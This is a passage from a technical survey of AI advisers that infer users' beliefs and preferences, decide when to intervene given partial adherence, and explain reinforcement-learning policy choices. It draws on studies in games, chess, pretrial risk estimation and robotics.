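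The distinction matters because the adviser should correct the false belief and respect the preference. The misinformed rescuer wants points and is about to lose 10, so she would want to know. The sociable rescuer also gives up 10 points, but she gains company, which she values at 20. Her choice is a mistake under the expert policy only because the designers left company out of its reward, so pressing her to go alone would substitute the designers' aims for her own.

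That argument is weaker when other people bear the consequences of her preference, as they would in a real rescue, and an employer might reasonably overrule her. Inference cannot settle whose aims should count. But when the adviser can't tell which rescuer it is dealing with, stating the travel time is safer than telling her to go alone, because it leaves the choice to her.

### Mistaken beliefs about how the world works

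Beliefs are much easier to infer when the adviser already knows what the user wants. If a rescuer cares only about points and chooses sensibly, her call in the four-hour case implies that she expects the trip to take less than two extra hours.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a general method. They assume that a user who performs badly may be choosing well given a mistaken belief about how the world works. In a Markov decision process, this belief is an incorrect transition function. Their program searches for the transition function that makes the user's recorded actions most probable under the softmax rule, given the known reward.

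Several different beliefs about how the world works usually explain a user's actions equally well. If she steers toward only one target, for example, a belief that every action leads straight there would explain everything she does. Reddy and colleagues therefore collect actions on several tasks with different known goals, which a single set of beliefs has to explain. They also tried restricting the outcomes a user might expect to ones that some real action could produce.

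In a test of the method, twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, each of which was a different task. Players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the program inferred that they thought the game was slower than it was. It then worked out where each player expected a key press to take the craft and substituted the action that would take it there. With this help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

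Players' agreement with "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" also rose, from 4.58 to 6.00, although nobody had taught them any physics. The program had adjusted the controls to fit the players' false belief without correcting it. This works well for someone who only wants to land. An adviser that leaves the decision to the user has to correct the belief instead, but it could use the same inference to identify which belief is wrong.

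Reddy and colleagues also simulated users with mistaken beliefs and tried to recover their preferences. A standard method that assumed users knew the true transitions learned the wrong rewards. The method learned accurate rewards when the researchers first inferred the users' beliefs from tasks with known goals and then held those beliefs fixed. Inferring beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than inferring beliefs first. A designer could follow the same order in the bomb game by asking players to aim only for points in the training rounds, and looking for signs of other preferences only afterwards.

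The method assumes that the user's beliefs about the world don't change, which is doubtful for someone still learning. In the continuous tasks, it described those beliefs with at most seven parameters. Reddy and colleagues say that using more would require better ways of choosing among the sets of beliefs that fit the user's behaviour.

### Asking about what behaviour leaves open

Users differ not only in what they want but in how much attention they pay to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied people teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table. Someone concentrating on keeping the mug upright may pass at varying distances from a laptop, and the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or didn't think of it. The formula for the probability of a demonstrated path τ shows why:

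$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Each φ_i is a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how reliably she acts on that concern. Only the product of β_i and θ_i affects what she does, so if one of them is zero, the demonstrations look the same whichever it is. The bomb adviser faces the same ambiguity with every missing arrow. A rescuer whose calls don't vary with the time left may have overlooked the clock or may not mind running out of time.

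Merker and colleagues' robot measures how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations, on the assumption that people hold steady the features they are attending to. It then names the feature that the person has probably neglected ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. The robot explains its uncertainty to draw out the person's preferences, whereas most explainable systems explain choices they have made.

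Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the reward it learned from their new demonstrations improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first acted out what it had learned so far. Most of this difference came from how the robot weighted the features, not from the explanation itself. Because people were attending to the named feature, the robot could give it more weight in the new demonstrations and the other features less. Without this weighting, demonstrations given after the explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

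With the explanations, participants overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the feature the robot named, whereas those who watched it act often misjudged what it had failed to learn. Participants didn't find the task any less demanding with explanations, though, and only five of the twelve preferred this version.

The study didn't test whether asking can distinguish inattention from indifference, because the researchers told everyone in advance that all the features mattered. In some of the simulations, a language model first removed features that a typical person would not consider necessary. This reduces the number of questions, but an adviser that did the same would never ask the sociable rescuer about company. For future work, Merker and colleagues suggest the simpler step of asking people whether a feature matters to them before collecting more demonstrations.

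### Forgetting as a source of false beliefs

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models users who make sensible choices based on memories that decay. For example, a user may have known the travel time an hour ago and since forgotten it.

The task is a T-maze, a classic test of working memory. The user starts in a corridor and can see only the squares around her. She has to look at an object, such as a ball, in a room at the bottom, remember it, and walk to whichever end of the T has the same object. She earns more for arriving sooner and nothing for choosing the wrong end.

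At every step, each sighting of the object has a probability θ of disappearing from the user's memory. With θ = 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance of surviving three steps (0.6³). The user has to work out her belief from the whole remembered history each time, because losing an old sighting changes what the rest of the history implies.

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy for each of eleven values of θ, from 0 to 1. At θ = 0, the user has a perfect memory, so she looks once and goes straight to the correct end. At 0.4, she looks several times before leaving. At 0.7, she sets off, forgets, and goes back to check. At 1, she guesses without looking. An observer whose model left out memory might conclude that the user who goes back likes the room.

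The adviser's problem is to estimate θ from the user's moves. It also has to estimate what she remembers at the moment, since a forgetful user is sometimes lucky. The number of possible memory histories grows too fast for an exact calculation, so Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, which works with a sample of them. The outer layer holds candidate values of θ. For each value, the inner layer holds many simulated users with that rate of forgetting, each with her own remembered history. After every real move, the program does the following for each simulated user:

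1. It applies one more step of forgetting to her memory.
2. It works out what she would now believe.
3. It calculates how probable the real user's move would be, given that belief.
4. It multiplies her weight by that probability.

The filter gives more weight to a candidate θ when users simulated with that value are likely to make the moves the real user made. The average error in the estimate of θ had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78, and was 0.0087 after 100. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the filter could not at first distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because different rates of forgetting can produce similar moves.

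The filter is unlikely to be this accurate with real people. The true value was always one of the eleven candidates, which are 0.1 apart, so the filter could be exactly right. The users were simulated, and they forgot and chose just as the filter assumed. The filter also had their goal and a correct model of the maze. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. Anyone rebuilding the system will also have to decide which definition of τ, their counterpart to β, to use. Higher values make choices more predictable in the main text but more random in the appendix.

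Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that used these estimates. At each step, it could stay silent, remind the user of something she had seen, or suggest a move. Its reward was the user's reward minus a penalty for each reminder and a larger one for each suggested move. Reinforcement learning determined only which kind of help to give, while fixed rules determined the content.

The assistant learned to leave users with θ up to 0.3 mostly alone. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave reminders and suggested moves much more often. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on suggesting moves, because these users would probably forget a reminder immediately. It tended to help at the end of an episode, just before the user chose which way to turn.

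In effect, the assistant learned when to correct a user's belief and when to suggest a move instead. An adviser that can only recommend actions doesn't have this choice. But the result depends on simulated users who believe every reminder and accept a suggested move only when they are undecided. The assistant also knew where the goal was, so it never gave a wrong hint. Zhu and colleagues report what kinds of help it gave, but not how much the users' scores improved.

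### Neural networks and language models

All the methods so far need someone to specify the task and the kinds of belief a user might hold. A neural network can learn to predict choices without this, if it has enough examples. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review how many it needs. In a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles, entrants had 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, and models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained network beat every existing theory, although a mixture of classic theories matched it and learned much faster.

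These figures are discouraging for personal advice. The competitions involved predicting what share of a group would choose each gamble, whereas an adviser may have only a hundred or so choices from the person it is advising. In the bomb study, the neural network was the least accurate of the five methods. An ordinary choice network also has no separate variables for beliefs and preferences, so even if it predicted perfectly, the adviser couldn't use it to decide whether to correct the user or respect her choice. Ho and Griffiths describe one way to use such networks to understand people's choices. Researchers compare the network with a simple, readable model, find where the network predicts better, and add the missing factors to the simple model until the two perform about equally.

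Language models have already learned a great deal about why people do things, so they need no training on the individual user. However, when asked about a character in a story, they tend to use facts the character doesn't know, as young children do in the Maxi false-belief task. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) addresses this with a program that makes the language model record, at each point in the story, the true state of the world and what each character could observe, now believes, and does. Only events a character observed can change that character's beliefs. The record can also include what one character thinks another believes. The system then picks the answer consistent with the record.

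With Claude Opus as the language model, UserHarness answered an average of 95.94% of questions correctly across five text benchmarks, 13.51 points more than AutoToM, an earlier system that combines language models with inverse planning. GPT-5.4 scored 72.61% when asked directly and about 95.6% with UserHarness. Telling GPT-5.4 to organise its reasoning around observations, beliefs and goals raised its score only to 77.72%, so most of the gain seems to come from keeping the record outside the model and applying fixed rules to it.

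The test stories make clear who was in the room and who heard what. An adviser for real users would have information about what was on the screen but not about what the user read. UserHarness treats everything a person could have observed as observed, and its rules, as described, don't account for forgetting. For example, if a clock was in front of a distracted rescuer, UserHarness would treat her as knowing how much time was left.

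*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sets a much harder test, in which a robot watches simulated people in a household and has to help at the right moment. The paper's system, MindClaw, keeps a table of where objects are and where each person thinks they are. If the apple is in the refrigerator and David thinks it is somewhere else, the table shows the mismatch, but the robot acts only once the mistake stops him from finding it.

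| System | Helped in time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 14.36% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 10.59% | 99.51% | 3.80% |

The high figures for silence mean little by themselves, since another model Zhang and colleagues tested got 100% by never doing anything. The belief table clearly mattered, because without it MindClaw completed no tasks and failed to start planning an action in 76% of the cases that called for one. Still, the complete system missed nearly two-thirds of the occasions when someone needed help. The contrast with UserHarness's 96% suggests that answering questions about beliefs in a written story is a small part of helping someone, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

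The families of user model place different demands on a designer:

| User model | Data it needs | What it can represent | What a person can inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse planning | A model of the task, a list of hypotheses and a few choices from the user | Beliefs, goals and uncertainty about both | Every hypothesis and its probability |
| Inferred picture of how the world works | Actions on several tasks with known goals | A stable mistake about what actions do | The inferred rules, if they have few parameters |
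| Memory model | A known goal, and a record of what the user saw and did | Forgetting and the false beliefs it causes | The estimated rate of forgetting and the simulated memories |
| Neural choice model | Thousands of choices, usually from many people | Almost any pattern of choice, without separate beliefs and wishes | Little beyond the predictions |
| Language model with a belief record | An account of what the user could see, but no training on the user | Beliefs in words, including beliefs about other people's beliefs | The record, but not how the language model filled it in |

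Inverse planning looks like the best fit for a task as small as the bomb game. A designer can list most of the plausible mistakes, and the adviser can assign each a probability and look for a situation or message that would distinguish them. A language model is more useful where nobody can list the possible beliefs in advance. It could propose hypotheses about a particular user, and inverse planning could then score them against her choices.

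## Deciding when to intervene and what to recommend

The simplest rule for an adviser is to speak whenever it expects the user to depart from the expert policy. Li and colleagues' bomb adviser uses this rule with a confidence threshold added. The rule has two faults. It ignores how much the departure matters, and it values each action as if the expert policy, rather than the user, would make the later choices. Correcting the first fault mainly changes when the adviser speaks, while correcting the second can change what it recommends.

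### Spending a limited amount of advice

Eric Horvitz proposed in 1999 that an assistant should weigh the expected benefits of stepping in against the drawbacks. Research on programs that teach other programs has addressed the related problem of how to use a fixed amount of advice. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a program that had mastered a game advise another that was just starting to learn it, but the teacher could name the right action only a fixed number of times. They set this budget mainly because they hoped to use the methods with human students, who have limited patience and attention. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) made a finite budget part of the formal definition of a teaching task and assumed that the student always follows the advice.

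Torrey and Taylor compared four ways of spending the budget:

- Early advising uses it up in the first states the student meets.
- Importance advising saves it for states where the choice matters. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action values, max Q − min Q.
- Mistake correcting requires the student to announce each action in advance. The teacher speaks only if the action is wrong and the state is important enough.
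- Predictive advising does the same with a prediction in place of the announcement.

Predictive advising adds an importance threshold to the simplest rule, and its success depends on how accurate the predictions are. In Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice over a long course of training, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. When the teacher and student used the same features to describe the game, the teacher predicted 79% of moves correctly, and predictive advising matched mistake correcting. With the same kind of student but a teacher that used different features, accuracy was only 61%, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. In a driving task where accuracy was around 50%, it was usually no better than early advising. The bomb adviser's 86% accuracy would be good enough by this standard, though its users were people and had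 only two actions to choose from.

The gap between best and worst is a crude measure once the adviser has a user model. Suppose three actions are worth 40, 39 and 0 points. The state has an importance of 40, but a user who is about to take the second action will lose only one point. A better measure is the loss to expect from this particular user:

$$G(s) = \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid s)\,\left[\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

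Here π_H(a | s) is the user model's probability that she takes action *a* in state *s*. If the adviser is 90% sure she will make a mistake that would lose her 10 points, the expected loss is 9 points. If it is 60% sure of a mistake that would lose her 50, the expected loss is 30. An adviser with a confidence threshold of 80% would send a message about the first mistake but not the second, even though the second has the larger expected loss.

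### What rationing does to people

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested selective advice on 1,096 people. Each participant read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to break the terms of pretrial release. An algorithm also estimated this risk. After the participant answered, a second program determined whether to show them the algorithm's estimate.

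Because users answered first, the program didn't need to predict their choices, only whether the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than theirs. It was trained to do this on 6,250 earlier human estimates. Its predictions were correct 74% of the time, and it showed the advice in 37% of cases. The quadratic score in the table is one minus the squared error, so higher is better. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

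| When users saw the advice | Quadratic score | Advice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68% |
| Every time | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

Good timing helped, but most of the possible gain could not be achieved in practice. Only the last group outscored the algorithm, and its adviser required the outcome of each case. People in the random group accepted advice more than twice as often as people who saw it every time, yet scored lower, so an adviser optimised for adherence would have picked the wrong schedule.

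The learned timing also changed which errors people made. False alarms fell from 38% with constant advice to 23%, but users missed 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms, up from 42%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful the two errors are relative to each other, which the program's training did not take into account.

Needless advice may also do harm later by teaching users to ignore advice. Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model this effect in *When not to help*. In their simulation, the advice is always right, and the user's engagement is the probability that she follows it. Each redundant message cuts engagement by 30%, so five in a row reduce it from 100% to 17%. Engagement recovers when advice saves the user from an error or when she makes one. The adviser has to infer engagement from her results.

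In Steyvers and Mayer's study, an adviser that planned ahead learned to stay silent in situations the user knew well. Users made 86.6% of decisions correctly with this adviser, 83.6% with constant advice and 65.1% with none. The gain over constant advice disappeared when users were right in only 80% of familiar situations, because the best policy was then to advise every time. Unlike the memory assistant that Zhu and colleagues trained, this adviser needs no fixed penalty for each message, because its model already accounts for messages reducing adherence. But Steyvers and Mayer had no data from people to support the rule for how engagement changes.

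A later experiment supports the rule for some users. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal-finance decisions. One group had an adviser that commented every time, while the other group's adviser stayed silent on two decisions. The instructions said this second adviser would speak when it judged its input to be beneficial, but the researchers chose the silences at random. Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions.

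The people who rated their own financial skills highest accepted 53.3% of the final advice after silences and 38.2% after constant advice. Everyone else accepted 68.1% after silences and 73.4% after constant advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Silence seems to have prevented a decline among the confident users. When their first answer was wrong, their acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session under constant advice, but rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, in the group that had silences.

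Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own view. Confident users did report less effort when the adviser was sometimes silent, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of acceptance. The comparison also slightly overstates the benefit of silence, because on the matching decisions the constant adviser sometimes urged people to swap one good option for another. Still, the frequency of advice should probably be adapted to the user. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, and their actual accuracy made no detectable difference.

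Language models don't seem to limit their advice well without such a rule. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared language models with human helpers as they watched a student reason through a problem. The models had an intervention frequency of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for the humans. They also intervened earlier, at 0.24 on a relative time scale where the humans averaged 0.74. Given fuller context, the models became more selective and waited longer.

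### When the best action is the wrong advice

Less research exists on what a system should say than on whether it should intervene. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, finds that the field has calibrated the decision to intervene better than the choice of intervention. Of the systems it covers, nine learn when and how to intervene, six use rules or thresholds, and the rest have a single fixed intervention.

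Suppose action A is worth 10 points if the user does the next step correctly and nothing otherwise, while action B is worth 6 points whatever the user does next. The expert policy always gets the next step right, so it values A at 10 and selects it. This user gets the step right 40% of the time, so for them A is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average. If the adviser can give advice only now, it should recommend B.

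The simplest rule fails here whichever option she is about to choose. If it is B, the adviser recommends A, which lowers her score by two points on average. If it is A, her choice matches the expert's, so the adviser gives no advice.

The answer changes if the adviser can also help with the next step. Let θ be the probability that she hands that step over to the adviser, and suppose she otherwise does what she would have done alone. She then gets the step right with probability θ + 0.4(1 − θ), so A is worth 4 + 6θ points, which is more than 6 when θ exceeds one third.

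Timing and content are therefore hard to separate. If she is heading for A and the adviser has a single message to spend, recommending B now raises her expected score from 4 to 4 + 2θ, assuming she is equally likely to follow either message. Waiting and helping with the next step raises it to 4 + 6θ, so the adviser should wait. (It might also teach her the step or take A off the menu, which "Better decisions now or lasting skill" and "What interpretability costs and what it gains" discuss.)

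The same problem arises in the bomb game. With four hours left and teammates three extra hours away, the expert policy values going alone at 40 points and calling at 30. But the 40 points depend on the rescuer also going alone at the next three bombs. Suppose she always calls for this type of bomb unless advised otherwise, and that a call made too late earns nothing and uses up the remaining time. If she takes the advice to go alone once, she earns 10 points and has three hours left. She then calls at the next bomb, which would take four hours, so she finishes with 10 points instead of the 30 she would have earned by calling at the first.

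If the adviser repeats the message at every bomb and she follows it with probability θ each time, going alone now is worth

$$10\,(1 + \theta + \theta^2 + \theta^3)$$

This exceeds 30 only when θ is above about 0.81. The discount factor had the same threshold in the first section, because the chance that she goes back to calling reduces the expected value of later rewards just as a discount does. If her adherence were 86.9%, as it was for Li and colleagues' users, going alone would be worth about 33 points, only slightly more than calling.

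### Planning for partial adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, turned this reasoning into a general method. The user has a baseline policy, which is what she does without advice, and the adviser has a recommended policy. What actually happens is a mixture of the two:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

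The adviser looks for the recommendations that make the mixture earn the most, which need not be the ones that would earn the most if she followed them all. The problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adviser's "action" is the recommendation. Its transition probabilities are

$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \theta\,P(s' \mid s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{base}}(a' \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a')$$

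and its rewards are averaged in the same way. Standard algorithms can solve it, and there is always a best solution that recommends one fixed action in each state. Applied to the example above, it gives the one-third threshold. The same solution is best whether the user deviates at random or picks the most damaging moments to deviate, provided she follows at least a share θ of the advice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use a five-state example to show what can go wrong without this correction. The user's habitual route leads to a state where she earns one point per period forever. A detour reaches the same state and earns her an extra 0.1 points on the way, so the optimal policy takes it. But at the detour she has a bad habit that leads to a state where she loses one point per period forever. This habit is normally harmless because she never takes the detour.

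The recommended detour takes her to the place where her habit is dangerous. If she follows each recommendation with probability θ, she ends up in the bad state with probability θ(1 − θ), by following the first recommendation and not the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, her usual route is worth about 98 points. Always following the advice would add 0.1 points, but following it 90% of the time would bring her down to about 80. The advice is better than no advice only if she follows it more than 99.95% of the time.

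As the discount factor approaches one, the loss grows without limit. So for any level of adherence short of perfect, there is some task in which the "optimal" recommendations leave the user worse off than no advice, by as much as one likes. That is a statement about the worst task for each level of adherence. In any given task, the usual optimum is safe to recommend once adherence is close enough to one, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's simulations suggest that "close enough" varies a great deal:

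| Simulated task | User's habit | Usual optimum is best advice when θ is at least | Largest loss from ignoring adherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine repair | Never repair | 0.88 | 13.3% |
| Drug dosage | Always low | 0.82 | 6.5% |
| Drug dosage | Always medium | 0.51 | 1.0% |
| Drug dosage | Always high | 0.20 | Close to 0% |

Losses are largest when adherence is low, and they depend as much on what the user does when she ignores the adviser as on how often she ignores it. If the adherence level θ is uncertain, the adviser can plan for the lowest plausible value, which the paper proves is the best cautious choice. The adviser can learn θ, like any measure of reliance, only from decisions where the recommendation differs from what she would usually do. Adherence that changes over time, as in Steyvers and Mayer's model, remains an open problem in this framework.

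The baseline policy is probably harder to get right. In the five-state example, the user's dangerous habit occurs only in a state she never reaches on her own, so a user model that learns only from her past choices could not learn it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the adviser can plan for the worst of a set of possible baseline policies, but someone has to choose how wide that set is. The risk is highest when advice puts people in a new situation, such as a doctor prescribing a treatment for the first time.

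### Adding the option to stay silent

In the mixture model, recommending what the user would do anyway has the same effect as saying nothing. Silence becomes a separate option when sending a message carries a penalty or can make an action less likely. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows for both. At each step, the adviser can recommend an action or "defer", which leaves the user to her own policy.

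They define adherence as the total probability that she takes the recommended action, which can vary by state and action. In the two-action example, this changes the threshold from one third to 0.6, since A is now worth 10 times the chance that she does the next step correctly. The threshold changes even though the user is the same, so anyone who takes an adherence figure from a study needs to check which definition it uses. This definition also allows for advice that makes the recommended action less likely. If she would do the step correctly 40% of the time alone but only 30% of the time when told to, the adviser should say nothing.

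To discourage trivial messages, Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty β from the reward for every piece of advice. The adviser then speaks only when the best advice from that point on would earn at least β more reward than staying silent to the end. A user who can't choose a value for β can instead cap the average number of messages, for example at three per game. A tighter cap acts like a higher penalty per message.

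They tried this on a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird crosses a grid collecting stars and avoiding walls. One simulated player went for the nearest stars, and the other concentrated on avoiding walls. With β = 0.3, the adviser helped each player where that player's policy was weak. It left the star collector almost entirely alone in the opening stretch, which had many stars and no walls, and mostly left the wall-avoiding player alone in the middle stretch, which was nearly all walls.

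No people took part, and the learning methods may need far more data than a person could supply. When the adviser knows the game and the player's policy and has to learn only the adherence, the worst-case bound on the number of games it needs grows with H²S²A, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For this small game, that product is over 20 million. The method should usually learn faster than the bound implies, but an adviser for real users would have to start from adherence rates measured in other people.

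### Advice that allows for the user's next moves: the chess study

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani et al., 2026) tested the central idea in chess. Chess advice usually comes from Stockfish, an engine that plays far better than any person. Its best move assumes equally strong play afterwards, so it may lead to a position an ordinary player can't handle.

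Their "value-aware" rule chooses the move with the best expected result if the human plays the rest of the game. The benefit of stepping in at position *s* with move *a* is

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q^{\pi_H}(s,a) - V^{\pi_H}(s)$$

where the first term is the expected result after that move and the second is the expected result if the human chooses this move as well. Both assume that the human's own policy, π_H, makes all later moves. If the adviser may intervene only once per game, the best intervention is the move and position with the largest Δ. For the user heading for A, Δ is 2 at the first step and 6 at the next, which again means waiting. In a live game, the adviser doesn't know whether a better opportunity will come, so it also has to decide when to stop waiting.

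Planning several interventions is harder than planning one, because each intervention changes who will make the later moves. An exact calculation would need the value of a game played partly by the human and partly by the adviser, which depends on the intervention rule the adviser is trying to find. Narayanan and colleagues approximate this value with the human-only values and have the adviser intervene whenever Δ exceeds a threshold. This should work well when interventions are rare and less well as they become common.

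A neural network trained on 256 million positions from the website Lichess estimates the human policy. It takes a player's rating as an input, so it can predict both the likely move and the likely result for players from near-beginners to masters. It models a typical player at each rating, not a particular individual.

The first simulation used 100,000 positions at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400. From each position, the network played out the game 64 times after the original player's move, after Stockfish's move and after the value-aware move. The value-aware move won most often at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish's move was more than 2% for players rated 800 and about 0.3% for those rated 2400, who are better at following up a strong move. However, the same network chose the value-aware moves and then played the human's part, so the simulation only confirms that the rule works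 when the user model is right, which the theory already implied.

In simulated games with repeated interventions, the value-aware rule beat Stockfish's moves for players rated 800 even when the adviser made up to half of their moves. For players rated 2400, it was ahead only when the adviser made up to about 5% of their moves. At every rating, Stockfish's moves were better once help was frequent enough, because the adviser was then more likely to be there for the next move.

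Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 players through local chess clubs, who played 600 blitz games against the network. Each player started 10 games after a human move, 10 after Stockfish's move and 10 after the value-aware move. Below a rating of 2000, players won significantly more often after the value-aware move than after either of the others (p < 0.001). In the lowest-rated group, the lead was more than 35%. Above 2000, there was no difference between the value-aware move and Stockfish's.

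This is the best evidence so far that the strongest move can be the wrong help for a person, but it gives little indication of how much an adviser would help in ordinary play. The researchers picked only positions where the network predicted a lead of at least 20% over both Stockfish's move and typical human play. This was reasonable because detecting the usual difference of 0.3% to 2.5% could have taken tens of thousands of games, but they don't report how common the selected positions are.

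The network also predicted a lead of at least 20% for the strongest players, but that lead didn't appear. One likely cause is that selecting positions with large predicted leads also selects positions where the network overestimates the lead. But the lead for the weakest players was larger than predicted, so selection can't be the whole explanation. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that their simulations undervalue Stockfish's moves for strong players and overvalue them for weak ones.

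Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri had some success in a cooking game with a simpler method, which chooses the intervention with the largest expected gap between human and optimal play. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same task with people, so it is unclear when modelling the user's later choices is worth the extra work. It should matter most where one decision affects the next. In tasks like Noti and Chen's, each defendant is a separate case, so there are no later choices to model.

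The chess players also never had to accept any advice, because the chosen move had already been played on the board. A real adviser would have to persuade the user, and a value-aware recommendation may be awkward to justify because the expert policy's reasons support a different move. The true reason for recommending B is that the user would probably go wrong after A, which depends on a forecast of her mistakes as well as on the position.

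## How a learned policy's choices are explained

An adviser needs to give a reason for its recommendation, but the expert policy outputs only numbers. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and sorts the methods first by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of events, or a single choice. The rescuer standing at a bomb mostly wants to know about a single choice. She could be asking what mattered, what would have changed the choice, what each option gains and loses, or what causes what, and no single method answers all of these questions.

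### What mattered here?

Feature-importance methods start from one state and the policy's network. The simplest method changes one part of the state at a time, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. When the state is an image, the method colours each part by the size of that change to produce a saliency map.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) presents saliency maps for a program that plays a small strategy game. To make the maps, the researchers altered whole objects, since single pixels mean little to a viewer. For example, they removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, or changed an object's health by 30%. The maps were brightest where a change affected the program's output most.

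A map like this can highlight something that made no difference to the choice. Suppose the rescuer has at least four hours left, plenty of bombs, and teammates three extra hours away. A map of the value of calling would mark the time left as important, but an additional hour raises the value of both options equally and leaves the recommendation unchanged. Moving the teammates two hours nearer changes the recommendation because it raises only the value of calling. To explain advice, the method should therefore measure changes in the difference between the two actions' values.

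Even then, the map doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect. A bright patch over the teammates shows her that their distance mattered, but not whether they were too far away or close enough. SHAP, a popular alternative, gives each feature a signed number. It takes the difference between the network's output and an average output and divides it among the features using a rule from game theory, so the numbers depend on which states the designer averages over.

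A more serious problem is that some saliency maps don't depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that some techniques gave the same results even when the network's parameters were random. Atrey and colleagues (2020) concluded that saliency maps alone could mislead people about why a game-playing program acted as it did. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites both findings as warnings.

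### What would have changed the choice?

The bomb adviser searches for counterfactual states one feature at a time, which is feasible with three features. An image has thousands of pixels, and changing one will rarely change the policy's choice.

Olson and colleagues trained neural networks to draw counterfactual images, which show changes to an Atari game frame that would make the policy more likely to choose a different action. One network compresses the frame into a short code and is trained to leave out information that would reveal the policy's next action. Another redraws the frame from this code and the policy's action probabilities, so any details that bear on the choice have to come from the probabilities. To make a counterfactual, the program shifts the policy's internal representation until a chosen alternative action becomes more likely, then redraws the frame. The user sees the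 original, the redrawn frame and a picture highlighting the differences. In one example from Space Invaders, removing an enemy changes the policy's action from "move left and shoot" to "move right".

To test the method, Olson and colleagues showed 60 people two programs playing Space Invaders, one of which could not detect the position of its own ship. Half of the participants then studied redrawn frames. In this group, the share who could identify the flawed program rose from 57% to 90%, and the share who could name the flaw rose from zero to 60%. The clue was that the ship never changed position when frames were redrawn for the flawed program.

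The other half studied real frames. From a store of 25 million, the researchers picked the frames most similar to the original in which the program acted differently. This group's success rate fell from 63% to 47%, though the fall could be due to chance. Many of the frames differed from the original in so many ways that the relevant difference was hard to find.

The real frames were therefore less useful than the imperfect redrawn ones, but redrawn frames can mislead. One from the game Seaquest contained two submarines, although the training data never showed more than one. A user who takes such a frame seriously learns how the policy might act in a situation that won't occur. A designer should also feed each redrawn frame back to the policy to confirm that the policy chooses the other action.

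A state can also be plausible but unreachable, a problem that *RACCER* (2023) addresses. With four bombs left, "you should call if you have two more hours" is true, but the remaining time can only decrease. RACCER searches the states that the program could reach by acting, and favours those it could reach reliably in a few actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) includes a version that searches for changes to past actions. Its explanation could be that the rescuer would have had time to call here if she had gone alone at an earlier bomb, which she can use in the next game.

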